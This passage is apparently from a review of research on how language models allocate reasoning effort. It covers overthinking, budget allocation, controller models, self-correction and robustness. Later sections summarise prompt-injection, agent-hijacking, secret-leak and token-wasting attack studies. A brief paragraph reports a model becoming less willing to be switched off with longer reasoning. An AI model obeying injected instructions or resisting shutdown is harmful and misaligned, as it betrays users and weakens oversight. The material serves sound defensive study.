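On MATH500, the model wrote 41% fewer tokens and lost 1.4 points of accuracy. To check whether it chose modes sensibly, the researchers also trained versions that always used one mode. The Short version scored 72.7% with 2,030 tokens, and the Long version scored 80.2% with 4,507. Picking between these two at random, in proportions that matched the model's average length of about 2,800 tokens, would score roughly 75%. The model scored 78.2%, and the gain of about 3 points comes from matching the mode to the problem.

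On GSM8K, the model used 76% fewer tokens but lost 5 points of accuracy. That is a loss of 3.4 points for every 1,000 tokens saved, compared with 0.7 on MATH500. After training on competition problems, the model apparently treated nearly all of GSM8K's school problems as easy and gave some of them too little thought. Whether the saving justifies the lost accuracy depends on how serious a wrong answer is, which the training reward fixed in advance.

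In an earlier attempt, the researchers trained a version with only two modes, Short and Long, on a number puzzle called Countdown. Whatever settings they tried, the model collapsed into using a single mode within 50 training steps. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and extra tokens didn't help the model solve the puzzles it had failed. Longer thinking therefore almost never changed the outcome, so the model had nothing to learn about when to use it.

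Kim and colleagues reduce the memory and computation needed to train a model to make this kind of choice. A single token at the start of their model's response determines whether it includes a section of reasoning or skips it. They first train the model to work in both modes, then have it attempt each question several times in each. The final stage of training adjusts only the probability of that first token, based on how often each mode succeeded. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they report a peak memory use of 41 gigabytes, compared with 147 for training on the whole response. They also report using about 2% of the training computation of earlier methods.

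Developers can also adjust how often the model skips reasoning by setting a threshold on the first token's probability. In a test on MATH500 before the final stage of training, a strict threshold sent 62 of the 500 problems to the short mode, and accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 83.6% when the model always reasoned. A looser threshold sent 155 problems to the short mode and reduced accuracy to 82.2%. The model could thus identify some problems that needed no reasoning, but it became less reliable as it skipped reasoning on more of them.

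### When longer reasoning loses a correct answer

A decision made beforehand about how long to think can't account for reasoning that later starts to go wrong. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied how answers change as reasoning continues. They tested two open models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 AIME problems with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They added the word "Wait" when a model tried to finish early, and forced it to answer when it reached the budget.

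The last column below applies a formula they propose for the net value of a budget, which is accuracy minus a charge that rises with length. The charge here is 50 points for the full 16,000 tokens:

| Budget in tokens | R1-32B accuracy | s1-32B accuracy | R1-32B accuracy minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% | 26.6 |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 31.6 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 34.0 |
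| 6,000 | 50.2% | 44.5% | 31.5 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 28.8 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 18.3 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | 4.9 |

Without the charge for tokens, the best of these budgets is 12,000. With the charge, it is 4,000, although Zhou and colleagues suggest about 6,000. The best budget also depends on the problem. On MATH500, it ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest, so any fixed budget is too large or too small for many of them.

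The table gives good evidence of diminishing returns but weak evidence that accuracy eventually falls. One AIME problem is worth 1.7 points, so R1-32B's drop of 0.9 points is less than one problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the same model peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a difference of about five questions.

Zhou and colleagues also report that, from about 7,000 tokens onwards, answers changed from right to wrong (losses) more often than from wrong to right (gains). But these counts don't fit the accuracies. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, they list 24 gains and 79 losses, a net loss of 55 correct answers on a test with 60 problems, yet accuracy hardly changed. The number of losses also rises when they start counting later, which is impossible if each count runs from its starting point to 16,000 tokens, as they describe.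 There is therefore little reason to trust the 7,000-token figure.

Their reading of individual cases is more informative. In 54 of the 80 losses they examined by hand, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one of these, the model had correctly counted 220 possibilities after 4,000 tokens, then decided it might have counted some twice and changed its answer to 198. In another 16 losses, the model tried a different method and made a mistake carrying it out. In the remaining 10, the reasoning had become repetitive or unfocused.

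These cases show that overthinking can reduce accuracy as well as waste tokens. How often this happens without intervention is still unclear, because the researchers overrode the model's decision to stop by adding "Wait". They also looked at 312 responses that ran past 8,000 tokens naturally, and found that accuracy was lower for longer responses. But harder problems tend to produce both longer working and more errors, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

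An automatic rule could stop the model when it shows signs of overthinking. Repeated changes to its intermediate answer were the sign most closely associated with losing a correct answer. Hesitant phrases and falling confidence were weaker signs. A rule that combined all three reached 97% of the peak accuracy with 60% of the computation. Zhou and colleagues don't report testing the rule on tasks other than the AIME problems, and they chose its signals to predict the same doubtful counts of lost answers.

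### Sharing one budget among several questions

When several questions share one token budget, a language model has to divide the tokens among them, as a student divides time among exam questions. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this time-allocation problem is hard. If each question needs a known number of tokens and earns no credit until it is solved, choosing which questions to attempt is the knapsack problem.

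Dividing a token budget between questions is easy when returns diminish. Suppose question A is worth 10 points, and the chance of solving it is 50%, 70% and 80% after one, two and three thousand tokens. For question B, worth 15 points, the chances are 30%, 50% and 60%. Each successive thousand tokens adds 5, 2 and 1 expected points on A, and 4.5, 3 and 1.5 on B. A model with 3,000 tokens can find the best division by using each thousand where it adds the most expected points. It uses one thousand on A and two on B, for 12.5 expected points.

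The same rule can fail if a question takes a lot of reasoning before there is any chance of solving it, just as the newspaper company couldn't reach its best six-hour plan by adding an hour to its best five-hour plan.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested how well reasoning models divide a total budget among exam questions. They made 50 exams each of 5, 10 and 20 mathematics questions. The model saw all the questions and their point values, was told its total budget, and could work in any order. Five of the seven models were open ones with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were the larger DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

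The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. The correlation between a question's position and when the model worked on it was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models also used fewer tokens on later questions, especially in longer exams. A question's point value made almost no difference to how much effort it got. When the researchers assigned point values at random, the correlation between value and effort was 0.00 in exams with 5 questions and 0.11 in exams with 20.

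Working in order is reasonable if a model can't tell which questions are better to work on, and leaving some out is unavoidable when the budget is small. So Fan and colleagues also checked whether the models had picked the questions that offered the most points per token. They gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and used the number of tokens it needed to estimate how many the question required. They ranked the questions in the 10-question exams by points per token. The questions that a model worked on overlapped with the top of this ranking by 59%, exactly the overlap expected by chance, and with the first questions in the exam by 76%. The models used about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the larger budget.

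The researchers also reversed the question order in exams where easy questions carried the most points. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower on average when the hard questions came first than when the easy ones came first. They mostly worked in the order given, so they spent tokens on hard questions worth very few points. Most of the smaller models lost few or no points from the change.

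Fan and colleagues also tested a fixed rule, in which they divided the budget equally and gave the model each question in a separate prompt. With 5 questions, the models did 2.6 points better on average when they divided the budget themselves. With 10, the two methods were about equal. With 20, all seven models did worse when they divided the budget themselves, by 5 points on average. Part of this difference may come from the distraction of having 20 questions in one prompt.

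Asking the models to plan their effort helped them spread it over more questions. In the 20-question exams, the open models worked seriously on 54% of the questions instead of 40%. But they still followed the order of the questions, and the link between effort and points didn't get stronger. On a second test, which asked for the output of short computer programs, four of the models followed the given order almost perfectly.

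The hardness theorem doesn't explain these failures. With 20 questions and a budget divided into 100 blocks, a controller given the chance of success after each block could find the best plan in about 200,000 operations. The models weren't given these probabilities and would have to estimate them before and during the work. But the point values were printed next to the questions, so a model could have used those without estimating anything.

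### A second model that watches the first

One response is to give the decision to a separate model. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter controller to supervise a reasoning model, which they left unchanged. The reasoning model pauses at the ends of paragraphs. The controller, which contributes nothing to the solution itself, reads the question and the working so far, then either lets the model continue or tells it to be more concise, skip inessential steps, or finish.

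The controller learns from the results of complete attempts. A wrong answer earns a reward of −1 whatever its length, so training doesn't reward the controller for cutting off an attempt that would fail anyway. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being short compared with the other correct attempts at the same problem. If three correct attempts take 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, they earn 1.5, 1.375 and 1.

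These are averages over three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond. The controller was trained only with the first model:

| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with controller | Reduction in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 53.7% |

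The reductions count only the tokens that the reasoning model writes, but the controller also has to read them. If the computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters and the controller reads every token once, each token takes 11 units of computation with the 7-billion-parameter model instead of 7. Writing 47% fewer tokens then reduces total computation by about 17%. For Qwen3-14B, the reduction in computation is about 40%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters would have to write 73% fewer tokens to offset the controller's computation. Reading is faster than writing, so the percentage of time saved may be larger, and Wen and colleagues report that the controller substantially reduced waiting time on the same amount of graphics memory.

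A large general-purpose model isn't necessarily a good controller. When Wen and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna as the controller without special training, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 50% to 30%. With MetaCtrl, accuracy rose from 50% to 56.7%, a gain of only two problems on the 30-problem test. Three other large models also lowered accuracy on this test, though they usually saved many tokens.

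Before training, MetaCtrl shortened reasoning too often. On the hardest MATH500 problems, it let the reasoning continue unchanged in 0.6% of its decisions before training and 77.2% afterwards. Performance also depended heavily on the size of the bonus for short answers. When the researchers doubled it, the controlled model did worse than the uncontrolled one on four of five tests.

### Controllers for agents

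Agents built from language models can make hundreds of calls to a model on one task, and before each they have to choose what to do next. An agent that is working on a proof might check a doubtful step, repair it or start again. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a Meta-Reasoning Agent that separates these decisions from the work. Worker models write proofs or programs, and a controller goes through four stages before it assigns more work:

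1. It updates a short summary of what the workers have achieved.
2. It lists possible next steps, without being told how much of the budget is left.
3. It compares these steps with the remaining budget and picks one.
4. It writes instructions for the workers and selects the earlier results they should see, or it stops and submits an answer.

The third stage is an estimate of the value of computation, but the controller makes it in words and doesn't calculate it. The controller's own calls count towards the budget. If it makes $c_t$ calls in a round and the workers make $w_t$, the budget falls from $b_t$ to

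$$b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t - w_t$$

Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with one that had the same workers but chose each action in a single call that included the full history of the run. They used three commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and four tests covering proofs, visual puzzles, long chains of reasoning and programming. With the largest budgets, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons. Its average gains on the four tests were between 3.6 and 4.2 points.

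When agents were allowed fewer calls, the controller could make them do worse. In the programming test, agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that they could run but not read. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent passed 56.6% of the hidden checks, compared with 62.7% for the simpler agent. With 1,200 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent did better, passing 67.2% to the simpler agent's 65.3%. This is much as would be expected from Horvitz and Breese's model of the resources a controller uses.

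Even with large budgets, the agents didn't use equal amounts of computation. With GPT-5.5, the simpler agent stopped after using about 18% of its 1,200 calls and passed 63.7% of the checks. The Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly the whole budget or more and passed 71.5%, a gain of about 8 points for roughly five times as many calls. Part of its advantage came from finding useful ways to keep working, which is valuable if calls are cheap and a better program is worth a lot. Calls also differ in length, and Dahal and colleagues draw no conclusions about efficiency in tokens or time.

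The controller was sometimes much better than the workers at recognising good work. On the proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's workers rated a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, counting ties as half, which is close to guessing. The controller, which used the same model but looked at the finished proofs separately, did so 88% of the time. GPT-5.5's controller and workers did almost equally well on the long chains of reasoning.

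Dahal and colleagues changed several things at once, including the four stages, the short summary and the controller's access to stored results, so the experiments don't show which changes helped. The Meta-Reasoning Agent also did worse than the simpler agent on one group of problems, about chess. From a preliminary look at the runs, Dahal and colleagues suspect that its extra checking unsettled answers that were already correct.

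## Whether more thinking protects language models from error and attack

Dahal and colleagues' controller may have lost points on chess by rechecking answers that were already right. But checking is one of the main reasons to expect longer thinking to make a model more robust. With more time, a model can look for its own mistakes, ignore irrelevant information, and recognise instructions an attacker has planted. Experiments support some of these expectations much better than others.

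### Reviewing an answer without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could correct their reasoning without any outside information. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for mistakes, and then answered again with the review in view. The tests were GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. After two rounds of review, all four models were less accurate:

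| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | CommonSenseQA before | CommonSenseQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4-Turbo's losses come to two or three questions. The researchers also tried other review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Some reduced the losses, but none produced a gain.

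Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would correct half of its wrong answers in two rounds and reach about 88%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from knowing which answers were wrong rather than from better reasoning.

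A review helps only if its true detections outweigh its false alarms, as with the monitors on the grid. This is harder with an accurate model because most of its answers are already right. GPT-4 initially scored 95.5% on GSM8K, so a review that spoils 2% of its right answers has to correct more than 42% of its wrong ones to break even.

Extra computation helped much more when Huang and colleagues used it for separate attempts. They had GPT-3.5 solve each GSM8K problem several times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with one attempt to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. When copies of the model criticised each other's answers, they reached only 83.0% with nine responses. Voting doesn't require the model to judge whether any answer is right, but it fails if most of the attempts make the same mistake.

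Voting and longer reasoning are different methods, although researchers often describe both as more inference-time compute. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that because the two methods fail in different ways, treating them as interchangeable makes results hard to compare between studies. Most of the experiments below extend a single line of reasoning, so they provide little evidence about voting.

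### Finding an error and repairing it

Huang and colleagues tested models built before developers began to train models for long reasoning. Newer models often interrupt their reasoning to correct it. Researchers can measure this ability by inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning and seeing whether the model recovers.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes a test that inserted errors into the reasoning of models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. Every model corrected some of the errors, including models whose developers had not advertised this ability. On MATH-500, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B recovered about as well as QwQ 32B Preview, a reasoning model. But the errors still meaningfully reduced the accuracy of every model except DeepSeek-R1. Training for reasoning may therefore strengthen an ability that large models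 already have.

To recover, a model has to notice that something is wrong and then find a correct way to continue. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examines these two steps separately in four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4). The researchers collected 15,200 worked solutions and had the models continue from altered versions of them 27,568 times. When the researchers inserted an expression of low confidence, the models tended to turn away from a mistaken line of reasoning, but they were poor at producing such warnings themselves while they worked. The paper concludes that the main obstacle to recovery is noticing the error.

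The models were also poor at repairing errors, solving fewer than 40% of the problems even when the researchers had located the error. Suppose a model detects 30% of its errors and repairs 40% of those, so it recovers from 12%. Perfect detection would raise this to 40%, while doubling the success of repairs would raise it to 24%. Improving detection would help more in this case, but the model would still fail to recover from most of its errors. The models tested are small and older than the reasoning models of 2026, which may be better at both detection and repair.

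One way to improve detection is to use a signal other than the model's written opinion of its work. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that estimates confidence in each reasoning step and has the model reconsider any step that scores below 0.5. This improved results overall, though the effect varied between tests. Because the model leaves high-confidence steps alone, it has fewer chances to spoil correct ones. A second look at finished work can also help. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged proofs much better as a separate controller than as the worker that wrote them.

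Another idea is to train models on solutions that contain deliberate mistakes followed by corrections. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that this doesn't work, even when researchers choose the mistakes to cover errors the model could plausibly make. One possible reason is that a model has trouble recognizing its own errors. If it has learned a false formula, it will probably use the same formula to check its result, whereas an inserted error may conflict with what it has learned. Tests with inserted errors may therefore overestimate how well a model recovers from its own.

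### Irrelevant and misleading information

Something in the question can also cause a model to make mistakes. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. In most of the experiments described here, they asked each model to reason up to a given budget or at a given effort level.

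In the simplest task, the question mentions two things, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Between the description and the question, the researchers inserted one to five irrelevant probability statements or code snippets. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. In its reasoning, the model often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions, as if every piece of information in the question had to be useful.

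OpenAI's o3 was less sensitive to these distractions. On the version with code, it improved as it reasoned more, but it had trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question imitated the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. When the researchers added more distractions, o3 did better, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

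Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predicted the grades less well. Several other models also became less accurate, while Qwen3-32B became more accurate. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with their actual grades made every model more accurate and largely prevented longer reasoning from reducing accuracy. The examples gave the models outside evidence to check their ideas against, which they could not get by thinking longer about the same question.

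Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose a weakness, so the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on several standard arithmetic tests, including one that adds irrelevant information to school word problems. Such information therefore doesn't always make longer reasoning harmful.

They also tested the models' safety-related attitudes. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be switched off fell from 60% with little reasoning to 47% with long reasoning. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it hardly changed. Most of the other safety tests showed flat or inconsistent trends. A developer who tests a model only with short reasoning could still miss behaviour that appears with longer reasoning.

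Models that answer questions about sound recordings have shown a similar pattern. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer, and a model with standard training gained no clear benefit. When the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, accuracy rose to a peak of 76.5%. When they also penalized overthinking, it peaked at 77.1% with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The task differs from those of Gema and colleagues, but the results suggest that the harm comes partly from how developers train models and that better training can remove it.

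More effort helps on some tasks. In *FutureSim* (2026), agents forecast world events as a simulation replays the news. GPT-5.5 became more accurate at higher effort levels, although its highest setting was no better than the one below. It also made many more tool calls at high effort, so some of the benefit may have come from collecting more information, which the models in the counting and grades tasks couldn't do.

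### Attacks that try to change the answer

An adversary deliberately chooses misleading input and can try again if an attempt fails. Developers of agents worry most about prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Other attackers try to make a model reveal secrets or help with something harmful.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning makes such attacks less likely to succeed. They gave the models, o1-preview and o1-mini, no special training against the attacks. They varied how much the models reasoned and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attack text or the number of attempts.

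In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked section that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as the right answer plus one. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but the success rate at a given strength usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most settings when the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained hidden instructions. More reasoning also generally improved accuracy in classifying images altered to deceive a model, and it improved accuracy on unaltered images.

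More reasoning did not always make attacks less successful. With very little reasoning, some attacks failed because the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. Their success rate rose as added computation let the model follow those instructions, then fell as further computation let it recognise that it shouldn't.

Extra reasoning gave little protection against attackers who could rephrase harmful requests. An automated attacker had up to 25 attempts to obtain information related to a forbidden request, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often removed the harmful purpose from the request, so the model's rules no longer clearly forbade an answer. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to this ambiguity and to a mismatch between the rules and the program that graded the answers. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law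 more reliably with more time but can't close a loophole that way.

They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The researchers then tried the successful attacks from each level on the other four:

| Level of reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
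| Success of attacks from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but they still succeeded. The success of attacks from other levels hardly changed above level 3. The protection from more reasoning therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Like Zhou and colleagues, they set the length of reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by forcing the model to continue or to answer. When they judged only the final answers, their results were close to OpenAI's. As QwQ-32B's reasoning increased from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and the share of cases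 in which it protected secrets in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every length.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to explicitly instructing the models not to follow any other instructions in the data. A longer budget gave the models time to apply that rule. This agrees with the OpenAI results, in which reasoning helped most when the model had a clear rule.

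### Tests on newer models

The evidence on models released in 2026 is less encouraging. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), the researchers trained a language model to write prompt injections and used it against GPT-5.6-Terra, which had to complete tasks as an agent. These are the overall success rates on a set of tasks called AgentDyn:

| Reasoning effort | Success with one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
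|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

Raising the model's effort from low to high reduced the success of attacks by about a tenth. An attacker with ten attempts against the model at high effort succeeded more than twice as often as one with a single attempt at low effort, so the number of attempts mattered far more than the model's effort. On tasks involving GitHub, an attacker with one attempt did slightly better when the model's effort was high rather than low. The researchers didn't retrain the attacker for each level, so an attacker designed for a model at high effort might do better still.

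Reasoning can also make an agent more vulnerable. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) compares Qwen-Flash with its thinking mode switched off and on. The table gives the success rates of one of the attacks in four simulated settings:

| Setting | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Travel | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Messaging | 46.7% | 71.4% |
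| Banking | 33.3% | 66.0% |

A second attack also succeeded more often with thinking on, except in the messaging setting, where its success rate fell from 90.5% to 84.8%. The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated injected goals but not at detecting them. The increase in attack success resembles the one Zaremba and colleagues saw at low levels of reasoning. This may partly explain why the results differ from those for GPT-5.6-Terra, since switching thinking on is different from giving more time to a model that already thinks.

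*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes a more general explanation for why the benefit varies: extra reasoning adds more robustness if the parts of an attack resemble material from the model's training. In its experiments, models that were already robust gained the most from further computation. Even a small amount of additional training on examples of attacks could therefore make a model's reasoning more effective. The hypothesis explains why a poorly protected model would gain little from thinking, but it doesn't by itself explain why thinking would make attacks on Qwen-Flash more successful.

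Newer or larger models aren't always safer either. In *INFUSE* (2026), prompt injections succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with GPT-5-Nano, a smaller version of GPT-5. These models differ in many ways besides how long they think, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. But differences this large suggest that the choice of model can matter more than the effort setting.

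### When the reasoning itself is exposed

OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its models from users, while open models show theirs. Wu and colleagues therefore also counted forbidden text in the reasoning as a failure, even if the final answer was safe. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. R1-Qwen-14B's score for resisting prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000, and its score for keeping secrets fell by about 60 points. Scores on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points.

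Part of this decline follows from the measure. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it, then the probability that this happens somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the probability of a leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Even if the risk varies between tokens, more text can't remove a secret that the model has already written. Good reasoning can lower the risk for later tokens, for example if the model decides early never to repeat the secret, but it can't reduce the total risk below what has already accumulated.

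How much a failure in the model's reasoning matters depends on the attacker's aim. A password is leaked as soon as it appears in the reasoning, even if the final answer omits it. Dangerous instructions are also useful to an attacker wherever they appear. With prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change what the model ultimately does, and Wu and colleagues accept that a bad score for the reasoning is less worrying in that case.

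The risk is more serious if the model can act while it reasons. Many newer models can call tools, such as search engines or other programs, before they finish thinking. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools while reasoning. Phi-4-reason avoided unsafe calls every time with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. Hiding the reasoning from the attacker wouldn't help, because an unsafe call takes effect even if nobody reads it. The models had no real tools, however, so this is preliminary evidence about deployed agents.

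Hidden reasoning can also leak. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their reasoning. Each model did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The success rate is low, but an attacker who wants one secret may need to succeed only once.

### Attacks on the amount of thinking

If a model sets the length of its own reasoning, an attacker can try to change that length. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable to other attacks. The same attack had much less effect on o1-preview. They point out that a monitor could detect such an attack, because the model would use unusually few tokens.

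They also looked at cases in which a model reasoned for much longer than usual at a given setting. More reasoning made the models safer on average, but at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of cases than in cases of typical length. In some of these long cases, the model seemed to be stuck in an unproductive loop.

This difference matters for a controller that decides when the model should stop thinking. If the controller has learned only that high effort settings are safer, it might respond to a suspicious input by letting the model continue. But if the input has drawn the model into a loop, continuing may be what the attacker wants. The number of tokens doesn't show whether the model has thought about the right thing.

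An attacker may also want to make a model waste computation. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who controls material a model reads can make it do a great deal of unnecessary reasoning while still answering the user's question. The company that runs the application usually pays for this reasoning. Users may see only a slower reply, and because the reasoning is often hidden, the cause may go unnoticed.

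Kumar and colleagues tested nine models on sets of factual questions and reasoning problems. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, o1 normally used an average of 160 reasoning tokens. Under attack it used 7,440, or 46 times as many, and still answered every question correctly. At $270 per million tokens, the price they give for GPT-5.5 Pro, the reasoning would go from about 4 cents per question to about $2.

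The attack's effect varied widely. On one set of problems about assigning people to teams, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew only from 440 to 600 tokens. Accuracy usually changed by a few points, but Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66% on murder mysteries. An attack meant only to waste computation can therefore also cause errors.

Kumar and colleagues later added tests of coding agents. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens in normal use and under the most effective of three versions of the attack:

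| Agent and model | Normal use | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 186 | 795 | 4.3 times |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 622 | 2.8 times |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7 times |

All the finished programs passed their tests, so a monitor that checked only the quality of the work, like the simplest monitors on the grid, would have detected nothing. The agents also wrote more outside their reasoning. Claude Code's visible output rose from 2,495 tokens to 10,545. A monitor that counted only reasoning tokens would have missed much of the waste.

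The obvious defence is to limit tokens. A limit of 3,000 would reduce the largest increase in o1's reasoning from 46 times to about 19 times. But if the model uses all its tokens on the attacker's material, it may never reach the user's question. The attack would then prevent an answer instead of just wasting money. A low limit would also cut short the reasoning on legitimate questions that need a lot of thought. Kumar and colleagues tested several existing defences and report that most either had little effect or made the model worse at its task.

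### When the model sets its own thinking time

Models can misjudge how long to think even when nobody is attacking them. Gema and colleagues tested models both with and without set reasoning budgets. Without a budget, they collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On counting questions with five mathematical distractions, about 70% of DeepSeek-R1's shortest answers and 30% of its longest were correct. The researchers saw no such decline when they set the budget.

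There was a similar difference on logic puzzles, in which the models had to use a list of clues to work out who or what belonged in each position. With set budgets, the results were mixed. Claude Opus 4 improved with moderate reasoning, got worse with more, and then recovered. When the models chose their own length, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all less accurate in their longer answers. In the shortest answers, the models tended to work through the clues systematically, while in the longest they often tested one possibility after another and doubted conclusions they had already reached.

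Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, which made Zhou and colleagues' comparison of natural responses hard to interpret. But it doesn't prove that the extra length caused the errors. A model that has made an early mistake may write more because the clues no longer fit together. If so, cutting it off would save tokens without producing the right answer, and starting again would be better. In either case, a controller can use an unusually long answer as a warning if it can compare the length with the model's usual length on similar questions.

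Extra thinking protected models best against attacks that tried to make them break a clear rule, provided that the reasoning was hidden and could not trigger actions. It was less reliable against the models' own mistakes, unless something besides the model's opinion showed where the error was. On some questions with misleading information, it did harm. A model that sets its own thinking time can keep the protection when it recognises that a question needs care, but an attacker can remove it by making the model think too little or about the wrong thing. None of these studies tested the same attacks on both a model with a fixed thinking budget and one that chose its own, so the size of this loss is unknown.
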